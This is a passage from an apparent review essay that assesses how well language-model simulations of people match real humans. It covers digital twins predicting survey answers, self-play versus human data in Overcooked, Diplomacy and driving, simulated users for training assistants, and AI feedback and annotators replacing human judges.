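| Random guessing | 35% |
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with demographics | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with survey answers | 69.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with interview | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with both | 72.8% |
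| Participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

On these figures, giving everyone the most common answer is already 75 per cent as accurate as people's own repeated answers, so the 85 per cent from 2024 is less impressive than it sounds. Interviews and surveys still make the simulations much more accurate. Park and colleagues also found that twins built from both interviews and surveys agreed with the person they simulated 73 per cent of the time, and with a simulation that had no personal information 64 per cent of the time. Peng and colleagues had found the opposite, with twins closer to the impersonal model than to the person.

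The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the choice of questions probably matters too. Park and colleagues' twins predicted a person's answers to a survey after seeing either that person's other answers to it or an interview covering many of the same topics. In the interviews, participants stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring it for about four in ten. A participant who mentions being a full-time student, for instance, probably doesn't have a supervisor at work. Peng and colleagues instead asked about situations that often had little to do with the original 500 questions. The choice of questions also seemed to matter in Ahn and colleagues' study, where twins predicted people's reactions far better on ten questions about public policy than on the other questions in Twin-2K-500.

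Interviews and surveys also improved predictions of personality. The correlation with people's test results rose from 0.73 to 0.86, compared with 0.95 when people retook the test. But predictions of choices in the economic games didn't improve. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' choices differed from people's real choices by 0.29 on average, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. The twins stayed too close to the choice that would earn a perfectly rational player the most. People's accounts of their lives and opinions may not show how they act when a stranger's money is at stake.

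Three of the authors have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, although they designed the study and collected the data before then. An independent team could use new questions to test whether the improvement extends beyond the topics the interviews and surveys covered.

### Spread and rare cases

Simulated people usually differ from each other less than real people do. In Peng and colleagues' study, the simulated twins varied less than their human counterparts on 154 of 164 outcomes. In three of the four datasets that Ahn and colleagues examined, the typical standard deviation among simulated people was between 49 and 63 per cent of that among real people.

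As with the simulated bedtimes, a narrower spread mainly removes unusual people. If opinions follow a bell curve, about one real person in 44 is more than two standard deviations above the average. With 63 per cent of the human spread, only about one simulated person in 1,300 is that far above the average. A company testing a product on 1,000 simulated customers might find no one that enthusiastic, while 1,000 real customers would include about 23 such people.

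Combinations of opinions become less varied too. Real Americans' answers to different questions are only loosely related, with an average correlation of 0.12 in Park and colleagues' data. In simulations based on demographics, the average was 0.36, and adding interviews and surveys brought it down to 0.21. A devout churchgoer who wants to legalise cannabis would therefore be rarer in the simulated population than in the real one, even if the simulation had the right numbers of churchgoers and supporters of legalisation.

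*When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) compared personas' answers with later answers from the people they represented in LISS, a Dutch survey panel. The personas did best on questions that most people answered alike, and worst on subjective questions and rare answers. They also failed to reproduce how people's answers to different questions were related. Jia and Sharma found that the pattern of human answers affected performance more than the choice of model did. If so, simulated populations are weakest in the cases that would make real people valuable as a source of variety.

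Simulated groups can also lose their internal variety. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, as summarised by Olteanu and colleagues, argue that language models treat members of a demographic group as alike, and that a model speaking as a member of a group often gives outsiders' views of the group instead of the members' own. Olteanu and colleagues think better models could conceivably overcome both problems. The twin studies also found some differences in accuracy between groups. Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. In Park and colleagues' study, interviews and surveys cut the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 percentage points to 2.7.

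A narrow spread also makes treatment effects look larger than they are. Researchers often report an effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' means divided by the standard deviation within the groups, so d rises when people vary less. In Park and colleagues' five experiments, twins with interviews and surveys typically exaggerated d by a factor of 4.9, and demographic personas by a factor of 8.2. The number of participants an experiment needs is roughly proportional to 1/d², so a researcher who used the twins' d to plan a study might recruit only about 1/24 of the people needed.

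### Widening the spread

Developers can easily make simulated answers more varied by adding random noise. A population that answered at random would vary widely, but the wrong people would hold extreme opinions, and those opinions would probably be too common. Added variety resembles human variety only if the averages, the shape of the distribution and the combinations of opinions also move closer to those of real people.

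Ahn and colleagues found a case where checking only the spread of simulated answers would have favoured the worse model. Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned a version of GPT-4.1 on participants' earlier survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the model's spread from 63 to 93 per cent of the human spread, but the error in its averages also rose, from 8.6 to 20.3 points out of 100. The fine-tuned model captured less than half as much of people's reactions to particular questions as it had before.

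The same was true of GPT-3, an older model. Its answers to four political questions had 99 per cent of the human spread, but they predicted individuals' answers less accurately than predicting the average answer for everyone.

The twins' answers lost some of the real distribution's shape as well as its width. Ahn and colleagues squeezed the real answers to each question to the same average and spread as the twins' answers, and the squeezed answers kept much more of the original lopsidedness than the twins' answers did. Stretching the twins' answers to the right spread therefore wouldn't solve the problem either.

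Simulations seem to match real people better when they are given more information about them. When Park and colleagues added interviews and surveys to demographic descriptions, the simulations' spread rose from 70 to 87 per cent of the human level, and individual accuracy rose from 60.4 to 72.8 per cent. At least some of the added variety must therefore have matched real differences between individuals. Across the eight kinds of distortion they measured, the extra information typically closed about half the gap between simulations based on demographics alone and real people.

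Short paragraphs that participants wrote about themselves were much less useful. Simulations built from them were the least accurate about individuals and had the loosest links between opinions. Park and colleagues attribute the loose links to noise, though they might look like a gain in variety.

Fine-tuning an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions brought its answers closer to human variety. The fine-tuned model matched 75.2 per cent of the survey answers and typically closed 69 per cent of the gap. In the economic games, though, it gave the same answer for nearly everyone. Even where this method works, it uses real people's answers to the same questions the simulation is supposed to answer.

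Writing more personas may therefore do little to widen the spread on its own. Peng and colleagues' twins were built from hundreds of real answers per person, yet they were still closer to the impersonal model than to the people they represented. Invented characters would give the model even less information, however many there were. Longer backstories may help, since Ahn and colleagues cite a method, Anamnesis, that used them to bring the distribution of opinions closer to the human one. A developer who only wants varied training examples can be less strict. For example, the project that turned Wikipedia articles into training questions could usefully vary the kind of user asking without checking that the mix matched real users.

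### When does a match count as evidence?

Kugele and colleagues argue that matching outputs isn't enough. They also compare virtual humans with laboratory animals. Mice share a long evolutionary history and many similar genes with people, but fewer than 8 per cent of promising cancer treatments developed in animals have succeeded in people. One drug caused organ failure in humans at a dose 500 times lower than one that was safe in animals. Simulated people share neither our evolutionary history nor our bodies, so Kugele and colleagues expect findings from simulations to transfer to real people even less well.

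The comparison slightly underrates language models, which are trained on an enormous record of what people say. But it shows why researchers should worry about what a simulation leaves out. Like Lee's rocket programmer, they can't simulate everything, so they have to justify what they omit.

Defenders of simulation hold it to a lower standard. Anthis and colleagues, in a 2025 position paper that Park and colleagues cite, call social simulation with language models a promising research method. Park and colleagues recommend using simulations to explore questions and study designs before collecting human data, and accept that their results don't show that simulated people can replace real ones. A simulation used this way only has to be good enough for the task, and a researcher can test whether it is. Ahn and colleagues similarly argue that a study of averages needs accurate averages but, unlike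 a study of particular people, doesn't have to get each individual right.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable*, think the method could work but isn't ready. They blame both the models and the way researchers design simulations. For example, a model may recognise that it is in an experiment and change its answers, and it may struggle to keep up a personality over a long conversation. In one test they cite, GPT-4's rating for human-likeness fell from 51 per cent after 3 turns to 13 per cent after 20. Much of their evidence comes from models of that generation, and some of it measures skill instead of resemblance to people, such as GPT-4's failure to earn as much as human traders. They expect better data, models and checks to help, so they disagree with the defenders mainly about how much has been achieved.

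Kugele and colleagues' objection is harder to answer when a researcher wants to know what people would do in new circumstances. Peng and colleagues tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option was preselected for them. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known experiment but not in a newly designed one. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the well-known experiment, so reproducing the effect there was weak evidence that the model could predict human choices in general.

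Fine-tuning has a similar weakness. Ahn and colleagues examined a model that its developers had fine-tuned on 170 social science studies. It accounted for 7.6 per cent of the differences between people in those studies, but only 0.7 per cent in 40 studies outside its training data. A small model with no such training accounted for 1.8 per cent in those 40.

Park and colleagues' experiments are more encouraging. Their twins exaggerated the effects but predicted well which experiments would have larger ones, with a correlation of 0.92 across the five. Five experiments are too few to show how well this would hold in others, and all five came from published research that may have been in the model's training data.

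One of the experiments that Park and colleagues repeated tested whether people become more willing to harm somebody they have come to see as less than human. The original researchers had reported that dehumanisation increases some kinds of violence, but Park and colleagues found no significant effect among their human participants. Simulations based on demographics or short personal descriptions showed a significant increase in willingness to harm, and those based on survey answers showed a significant decrease. Simulations that included interviews showed no significant effect, like the real participants. Park and colleagues needed the results from real people to tell which simulations were accurate.

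## Do systems trained among simulated people work among real ones?

A simulated person can be a good training partner without closely resembling any real individual, much as a robot can learn to slide a real mug by practising on tables with made-up friction. Researchers can test this by training a system among simulated people and then trying it with real ones. Such systems have worked well in simple cooperative games, and one has learned to drive well in simulated traffic. In Diplomacy and in conversation, systems have done better when their training used records of real people.

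### Sharing a kitchen

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they make and deliver onion soup for a joint score. Some agents trained by self-play, and others trained in a population of agents that all played each other. A third group trained with a small network that had learned to imitate people from about eight recorded games per kitchen.

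The self-play agents did very well with copies of themselves and much worse with an imitation of a human player. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played in five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agents that had practised with the human model scored highest in three kitchens and roughly matched the best of the others in the remaining two.

The self-play agents had learned rigid habits. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one, so an agent might stand waiting for soup from the top pot while its human partner filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they would usually walk only one way round and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The simulated test exaggerated the agents' disadvantage, which was smaller with real people than with the imitation player, probably because real people worked out what the agent was doing and adapted to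 it.

The human model was crude and sometimes got stuck, so it may have helped simply by being unpredictable. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, because the agents from the mixed population had failed too. But agents that learn together tend to play alike, so the mixed population may have offered little variety.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried harder to create variety, using a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point, so that the agents could settle into different habits. They kept an untrained, a half-trained and a fully trained version of each agent. Then they trained a new agent to work with all 96 of these partners, which no longer learned.

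In one study, 114 people each played 20 one-minute rounds with various agents. Teams that included the new agent delivered the most soup on average. Participants also preferred it to every other kind of agent, including one that had practised with a model of human play.

Much of the benefit came from training with less skilled partners. Without untrained and half-trained partners in training, the new agent's deliveries per game fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with an imitation human and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner. Adding partners with different network designs brought no further improvement.

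This is good evidence that an artificial population can replace human training data in a simple game. It is weaker evidence that artificial partners are better than human data, because Strouse and colleagues built their model of human play from only a few games per kitchen. They also warn that a more complicated game might need an unrealistically large population.

An artificial population can also lack preferences that real people have. All 32 agents were trying to maximise the game's score, but people sometimes want other things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) reports that Fictitious Co-Play fails when a person has a preference, such as one for tomatoes, that no partner in the pool shares. It also reports that models trained to imitate people missed some of the ways people play, so using human data didn't guarantee that every way of playing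 was covered either.

Later researchers looked for the missing habits more systematically. A method called CoMeDi creates partners that work well with copies of themselves but badly with each other, which pushes each one towards a different convention, or way of sharing the work. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) found that people playing Overcooked also follow several conventions. An agent trained with CoMeDi's partners was the only one in the study to beat the average score of people playing with a human expert, though only narrowly. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) trains a model of possible partners on simulated agents, then uses a small amount of human data to focus on the more humanlike ones.

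In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), Jha, Carvalho and colleagues varied the kitchens instead of the partners. Each agent practised with a single partner across a huge range of layouts, drawn from computer generators that can produce billions of them. Because an agent couldn't rely on a routine memorised for one kitchen, it had to learn habits that are useful anywhere, such as getting out of the way. Carroll and colleagues had suggested such an experiment six years earlier. The resulting agents worked better with real people than agents trained by competing methods did, and they needed no human data.

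### Which side do people walk on?

Self-play produced superhuman chess players, but its agents worked awkwardly with people in a cooking game because cooperation often depends on knowing which of several good solutions the other person will choose. Strouse and colleagues give the example of two agents who meet face to face and have to get past each other. Suppose an agent meets a stranger in a corridor, and each can keep to their own left or right. Both score 1 if they pass and 0 if they collide.

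| | Stranger keeps left | Stranger keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps left | 1 | 0 |
| Agent keeps right | 0 | 1 |

A set of choices is an equilibrium if nobody can do better by changing only their own. Here "both left" and "both right" are equally good equilibria. Two copies of an agent learning by self-play may settle on either, and will then never collide with each other. If 90 per cent of people in the building keep left, an agent that learned "left" will pass nine strangers in ten without colliding, and one that learned "right" will pass only one in ten. The agent can't find out which side people keep to through more self-play, but it probably can by watching a few of them walk down the corridor.

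Compare this with a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A goalkeeper facing a penalty must dive left or right, and let's assume she saves every shot on the side she chooses. If she picks a side by tossing a coin, she saves half the shots, whatever the kicker does. In general, an equilibrium strategy x* in such a game guarantees at least a fixed value v against every opposing strategy y:

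min over y of u(x*, y) = v.

She can find this strategy without ever seeing a human kicker, but it might not be her best strategy against a particular one. If she knew that he aims left 90 per cent of the time, she could save 90 per cent of his shots by always diving that way. So information about people can be useful in a zero-sum game, but she doesn't need it to be safe.

Carroll and colleagues show that another player's mistake can help an agent in a competitive game but hurt it in a cooperative one. In their competitive example, the agent's expected score is 3, but its opponent makes a mistake and it scores 7. In their cooperative example, the agent's expected score is 8, but its partner makes a mistake and it scores 1.

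An agent that adapts can sometimes succeed without knowing the convention in advance. Suppose it meets the same person ten times, and that person always keeps to one side. If the agent guesses the first time and copies the person afterwards, it will pass successfully 9.5 times on average. Practising with varied partners can teach agents to adapt this way, which may be why Fictitious Co-Play worked. But adapting doesn't help when the agent meets each stranger only once and has no time to watch what they do.

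### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power, compete for territory. They all move at once, and a player usually needs support from others to make progress. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to infer each other's intentions from moves on the board.

In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA without human data. In a zero-sum two-player variant, DORA became better than human experts. A version trained for the full seven-player game played in a way that was incompatible with agents whose training had started from human games. The researchers took this as the first strong evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria, and DORA had apparently found one that people don't use.

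A year later, many of the same researchers tried adding human data in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They first trained a model to imitate recorded human games. Then they trained an agent by self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation model. If τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a, and u(a) is how good the action is against the other players' current strategies, the agent chooses its own probabilities π to maximise

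E[u(a)] − λ × KL(π ‖ τ), with a drawn from π.

The KL term measures how far π is from human play, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The solution is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × e^(u(a)/λ).

Suppose people in the corridor keep left 90 per cent of the time and λ is 0.5. Two copies of an agent begin by choosing sides at random. Left and right are then equally good, so the formula copies people, and both agents start keeping left 90 per cent of the time. Left is now the better choice, so at the next step they keep left about 98 per cent of the time. The human data has moved self-play towards people's convention, and self-play has made the agents follow it more reliably than people do. If λ were very large, the agents would just copy people, including their mistakes. If it were tiny, two agents that started out strongly favouring the right would keep right.

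The researchers entered two versions of their agent, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, ranging from beginners to experts. Both versions had higher average scores than every other participant who played more than two games.

Diplodocus needed data on how people play, even if they didn't play well. This makes it hard to say how much human data such systems need, because the number of habits they must learn varies with the task. Which side of a corridor people use is one bit of information, but Diplomacy players have habits for an enormous number of positions.

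### Driving

Drivers have to coordinate with strangers. Even so, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving system for 1.6 billion simulated kilometres without any recordings of human drivers. Copies of the system made up the traffic around one another, and the researchers gave them different priorities so that some drove more aggressively than others.

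The system beat earlier ones on three benchmarks. One was CARLA, which Liu and David describe as an open-source simulator with roads, buildings and vehicles at real-world scale. The other two, nuPlan and Waymax, recreate situations recorded on real roads. In simulation, the system averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

Self-play didn't teach the system to drive on the wrong side of the road, because the simulator's maps specify the direction of each lane. Without that information, half of all systems might have learned the wrong side, as the corridor example suggests. The simulator's scoring rules also penalise offences such as driving through a red light. People had already written down many of the conventions a driver needs, so the system could learn them without watching anyone drive.

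The benchmarks are less informative about unwritten conventions, such as how drivers negotiate a narrow street with cars parked on both sides. In many tests based on recorded traffic, the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements regardless of what the system does. If the system pulls out in front of a recorded van, the van may drive straight into it even though a real driver would have braked. The system may also benefit when a recorded driver slows down to let an earlier car through, even though it did nothing to make the driver yield. In some tests the other vehicles do react, but they follow simple rules rather than behaving like human drivers.

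The system also received the positions of nearby vehicles directly from the simulator, whereas a real car has to work them out from its sensors. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested it only in simulation, so they didn't measure how often it would crash among real people who react to it. Their results do show that self-play can teach a great deal about driving, including how to handle situations that real drivers got into.

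American roads have slightly more than one death per 100 million miles driven. To show on real roads, with 95 per cent confidence, that its self-driving cars cause no more than one, a company would have to drive them about 300 million miles without a death. If the true rate were exactly one per 100 million miles, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be about e^(−n/100,000,000), which falls to 5 per cent when n is about 300 million. This makes simulation attractive for testing rare events, as long as the company can check the simulator.

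Waymo uses both road data and simulation to develop its driverless taxis. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu and colleagues at Waymo trained a system on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving, and also rewarded it for avoiding failures such as collisions as it practised in simulation. In the hardest scenarios, it failed over 38 per cent less often than a system trained by imitation alone. In February 2026, Waymo described a newer simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. It can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado. The company also learns from its taxis how real drivers and pedestrians respond to them.

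### Simulated users in conversation

Conversation has fewer written rules than driving. Most user simulators are language models instructed to act as users. But developers normally train language models to be helpful assistants, which can make them unrealistic users.

*Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) describes UserLM-8b, a more realistic user simulator built at Microsoft. The researchers trained it on about 344,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, to write the user's messages instead of the assistant's. They also gave it a short summary of what each user wanted, so that developers could later tell it what to ask for.

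One of their tests shows why an ordinary assistant can simulate a user poorly. The simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, dropped the role and tried to answer its own question about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for UserLM-8b. GPT-4o also almost never ended a conversation at the right point.

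Naous and colleagues then had GPT-4o help simulated users with mathematics and programming problems. It scored 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. UserLM-8b phrased requests less directly, repeated itself more, and often added demands of its own.

The researchers interpret the lower score as more realistic, but they didn't have real users attempt the same problems, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. A simulated user can also make an assistant fail for unrealistic reasons, for example by misstating the problem.

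Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer requests for an airline or a shop by searching and changing a database. They gave 451 people and 31 user simulators the same 165 tasks and the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with real people and up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models that played customers made the agent look better than it was. They tended to give all the details at once and rarely expressed annoyance. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite and 1 per cent were short, compared with 15 per cent and 29 per cent of real people's messages.

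Zhou and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and users' ratings into an index from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. UserLM-8b, a specialised user simulator, scored 62.0, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The assistant succeeded less often with UserLM-8b and the other specialised simulators than with real people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the simulators' difficulty following detailed instructions. An assistant's low success rate with a simulated user is therefore not enough to show that the simulated user is realistic.

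Telling a model to act more like a person didn't solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a persona based on the differences they had found and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the model's behaviour became more human, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Their human participants were also role-playing, because the flights and orders they asked about weren't their own. A customer about to miss a real flight might well be less patient, so the true gap could be larger.

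### Does a better simulator train a better assistant?

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant, each with a different user simulator, and kept everything else the same. Other language models judged the conversations and supplied the rewards.

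The simplest simulator was a language model instructed to act as a user. A second added personas, such as an impatient user who expects quick answers. A third was the same underlying model fine-tuned on messages from real WildChat users, much like UserLM-8b.

The researchers recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each participant compared two assistants side by side for at least five turns. The researchers also used WildBench, a test in which language models judge assistants' replies in real users' conversations. The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the original one.

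| Simulated user during training | Win rate with people | Win rate on WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 50.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing model with personas | Not tested | 61.3% |
| Model fine-tuned on real users' messages | 58.1% | 68.4% |

Training the assistant with the role-playing model made no detectable difference to real people, although its average score with that model rose from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. When Suh and colleagues paired it with the fine-tuned simulator, it scored only 72.9. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 82.5 with that simulator and 88.7 with the role-playing model, which it had not trained with.

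Personas helped, which supports the idea that artificial variety is useful, but they helped less than human data. Using a larger model to play the user helped only when that model had been trained on real messages. Without that training, a larger model presumably writes more fluently but no more like the people who type short, confusing requests.

The advantage of human data depended on the task. On WildBench, it was largest in creative writing, where the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 12.9 percentage points more of the judges' requirements than the one trained with the basic role-playing model. The two assistants did not differ significantly in mathematics or programming, where the correctness of an answer usually doesn't depend on who asked.

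These results may be compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues, who rated UserLM-8b poorly, because a simulator can be too unreliable to play τ-bench customers and still be useful for training an assistant to help with stories. τ-bench customers have to keep track of order numbers and detailed instructions, while somebody who wants help with a story can change their mind freely.

They also differ from the Overcooked results, in which an artificial population was better than a model of human play. That model had learned from a handful of games, while Suh and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of conversations to draw on. There are also far more ways to ask for help with a personal statement than to do a task in Overcooked, so an artificial population is more likely to miss some of the ways people ask.

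The experiment used a model with only 3 billion parameters as the assistant, and larger assistants may have less to learn from simulated users. Few other studies can settle whether such training works with real people, because researchers often test these assistants only on simulated users or on very few people. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) notes that an earlier project, UserRL, included only a preliminary study with five participants.

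### Different kinds of user

An assistant's average success rate can hide large differences between users. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to complete shopping tasks from τ-bench. They chose 18 tasks so that the agent, GPT-4o, had an overall success rate of exactly 50 per cent with simulated users. With American participants, its success rate was 45.2 per cent, fairly close to the simulated result.

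The agent succeeded 50.6 per cent of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 per cent of the time with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the gap was almost 19 percentage points, though the study included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have had a good estimate of the success rate for the white speakers but would not have known that the rate was lower for the Black speakers.

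The simulation also mispredicted which tasks were difficult. On tasks where the agent had succeeded in 60 per cent of simulated attempts, it succeeded with 39 per cent of Americans. On tasks where it had failed every simulated attempt, it succeeded with 31 per cent. Some of the difference on this second group is probably due to chance, because the researchers sorted tasks using only five simulated attempts each. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt will fail all five about 33 per cent of the time.

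Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, use "user entropy" to mean the differences in how actual users phrase questions, fit AI into their work and interpret its answers. The term doesn't refer to Shannon entropy, and they distinguish it from randomness in the model's own answers. They argue that most tests of AI treat these differences between users as noise, although they can determine whether a product succeeds.

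The distinction matters even when the average is right. Let Y be 1 if a conversation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let U be the user. The total variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | U]) + E[Var(Y | U)].

The first part is variation between users, and the second is variation between attempts by the same user. Suppose an assistant succeeds 60 per cent of the time. Everyone may have a 60 per cent chance on each attempt, in which case a person who fails can try again. Or the assistant may always work for six people in ten and never work for the other four. The total variance is 0.24 in both cases, but it all comes from variation between attempts in the first case and from variation between users in the second. A simulation in which every user behaves alike can't reveal the second case, even if it gets the 60 per cent exactly right.

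Schwartz and Waters are setting up a programme called FRAME to measure such differences. Large panels of people will use commercial AI systems for realistic tasks and describe how they adapted the systems or why they gave up on them. The paper describes the plan but has no results yet, so it can't show how much of the variation a good simulator would miss.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a cheaper compromise, in which developers compare many agents using simulated users, then ask people to complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. Estimating a success rate near 64 per cent to within 4 percentage points takes about 550 conversations with different people, which most AI companies could easily afford. Doing this for each of ten groups of users would take about 5,500 conversations, and the company would first have to know which groups to look for.

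## Can simulated people decide what is true about people?

A simulation can predict what people will do, but their actual behavior determines whether the prediction was right. If a simulated electorate rejects a bypass and the real one votes for it, the town has chosen the bypass, however good the simulation is.

Some questions have answers that don't depend on what anyone thinks, such as whether a proof is valid or whether a bridge can carry a 40-tonne lorry. An AI can answer these with a proof checker or a load test, and opinions from real or simulated people would be a poor substitute. But people themselves determine which soup they prefer, how they will vote and whether an explanation made sense to them.

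People aren't always right about themselves. Someone may tell a pollster that she will vote and then stay at home, and a model that knew her voting record might have predicted this better than she did. But whether the model was right still depends on what she did, even though she was wrong about it beforehand, so researchers have to specify whether they want to know what people say or what they do.

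A town could agree to let a simulated electorate decide whether to build a bypass, much as two firms might let an arbitrator settle a dispute. The town would then follow the simulation's decision, but the simulation could still be wrong about whether the residents want the bypass.

### Learning preferences from a model

Many questions that AI developers care about are partly about people. Someone who asks for help with a letter to her landlord needs an accurate account of the law, but only she can say whether the tone is right.

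Developers often teach models such preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to write responses that the reward model scores highly. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses a language model in place of the people. In the notation of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), developers replace

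P_human(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) with P_AI(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x),

where each term is the probability of preferring response y₁ to response y₂ when the request is x. How well this works depends on how closely the two probabilities agree.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some assistants on AI feedback (RLAIF) and others on human feedback (RLHF). The AI labeller read each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, because language models can favour a response for its position. People then compared the assistants' responses with those of an assistant trained on neither kind of feedback. They preferred the RLAIF assistant 71 per cent of the time for summaries and 63 per cent for helpful conversation, compared with 73 and 64 per cent for the RLHF assistant. The differences between RLAIF and RLHF were small enough to be due to chance. In a safety test, people judged 88 per cent of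 the RLAIF assistant's responses harmless, compared with 76 per cent for RLHF. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

This is good evidence that a model can predict widely shared preferences well enough to train an assistant. It doesn't show that developers can do without people, because people judged the results. If another language model had judged them and preferred the RLAIF assistant, nobody could have told whether the assistant had improved or the two models favored the same kinds of responses.

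In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) collected users' complaints from real conversations and had a model revise its responses with and without seeing the complaint. The revisions fixed the problem 89 per cent of the time with the complaint and 70 per cent without it. For cases where only the revision made with the complaint had worked, they asked a stronger model to choose the better revision or declare a tie. It chose the working revision only 34 per cent of the time.

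Those figures are shaky, because a model also judged whether each revision had fixed the problem, and its judgments agreed only weakly with a human checker's. The checks were much more reliable for errors the researchers had planted, such as the name of the wrong software library. For those errors, the judge chose the corrected revision 55 per cent of the time. Planted errors have answers that don't depend on anyone's preferences, so a better model could presumably learn to catch them without users.

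A model can also be systematically wrong about what people like. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit, and had four language models write answers for different levels of popularity. When aiming for higher popularity, the models added evidence, causal explanations and step-by-step justification. On the real sites, emotional and vivid answers tended to do better, while explicit reasoning made little difference and may have hurt slightly. The researchers then fitted a rule for predicting popularity to each model's answers. These rules failed to predict the popularity of real answers, with correlations between −0.10 and −0.04.

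The researchers treat votes as a measure of engagement, which isn't quite the same as preference. They also used their findings to trim over-explained passages from the models' answers, then had people compare the trimmed answers with matched real ones. People preferred the trimmed answers 67 per cent of the time, even though they more often judged the real ones to be human writing. A model may therefore be able to write answers that people prefer to human ones, but in this case the researchers needed a million real answers to find out what was wrong with its writing.

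### Replacing an annotator

Researchers also use language models to label data such as reviews or medical images. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for deciding when this is justified. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items. For each person, the researcher compares how well that person's labels and the model's labels match those of the other people. The model passes if it does at least as well as half of the people. The test gives the model some leeway because it is cheaper, and checks that the result isn't due to chance.

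On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six models passed with at least one prompting method. Results also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, for example, all the models passed on features involving colour but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

Calderon and colleagues also prove that, to get a perfect score, a model must always give the majority's answer if the labels are categories and the average if they are numbers. If six of ten people prefer one logo and four prefer another, this model chooses the first logo every time. That makes it an excellent substitute for one annotator when a researcher wants a single label per item. But ten copies of it would all agree, so a company that relied on them would not learn that four in ten people prefer the other logo.

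*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for datasets in which different people label different items. The researchers repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, replace one with the model's label, and measure how much agreement among the three changes. With the recommended settings, the model passes if they can be confident that disagreement rises by no more than 10 per cent.

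They tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations (35 per cent), and in 47 per cent when each model used its best prompting technique. Results varied widely by task. Every model passed when labelling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, where the human annotators agreed almost perfectly.

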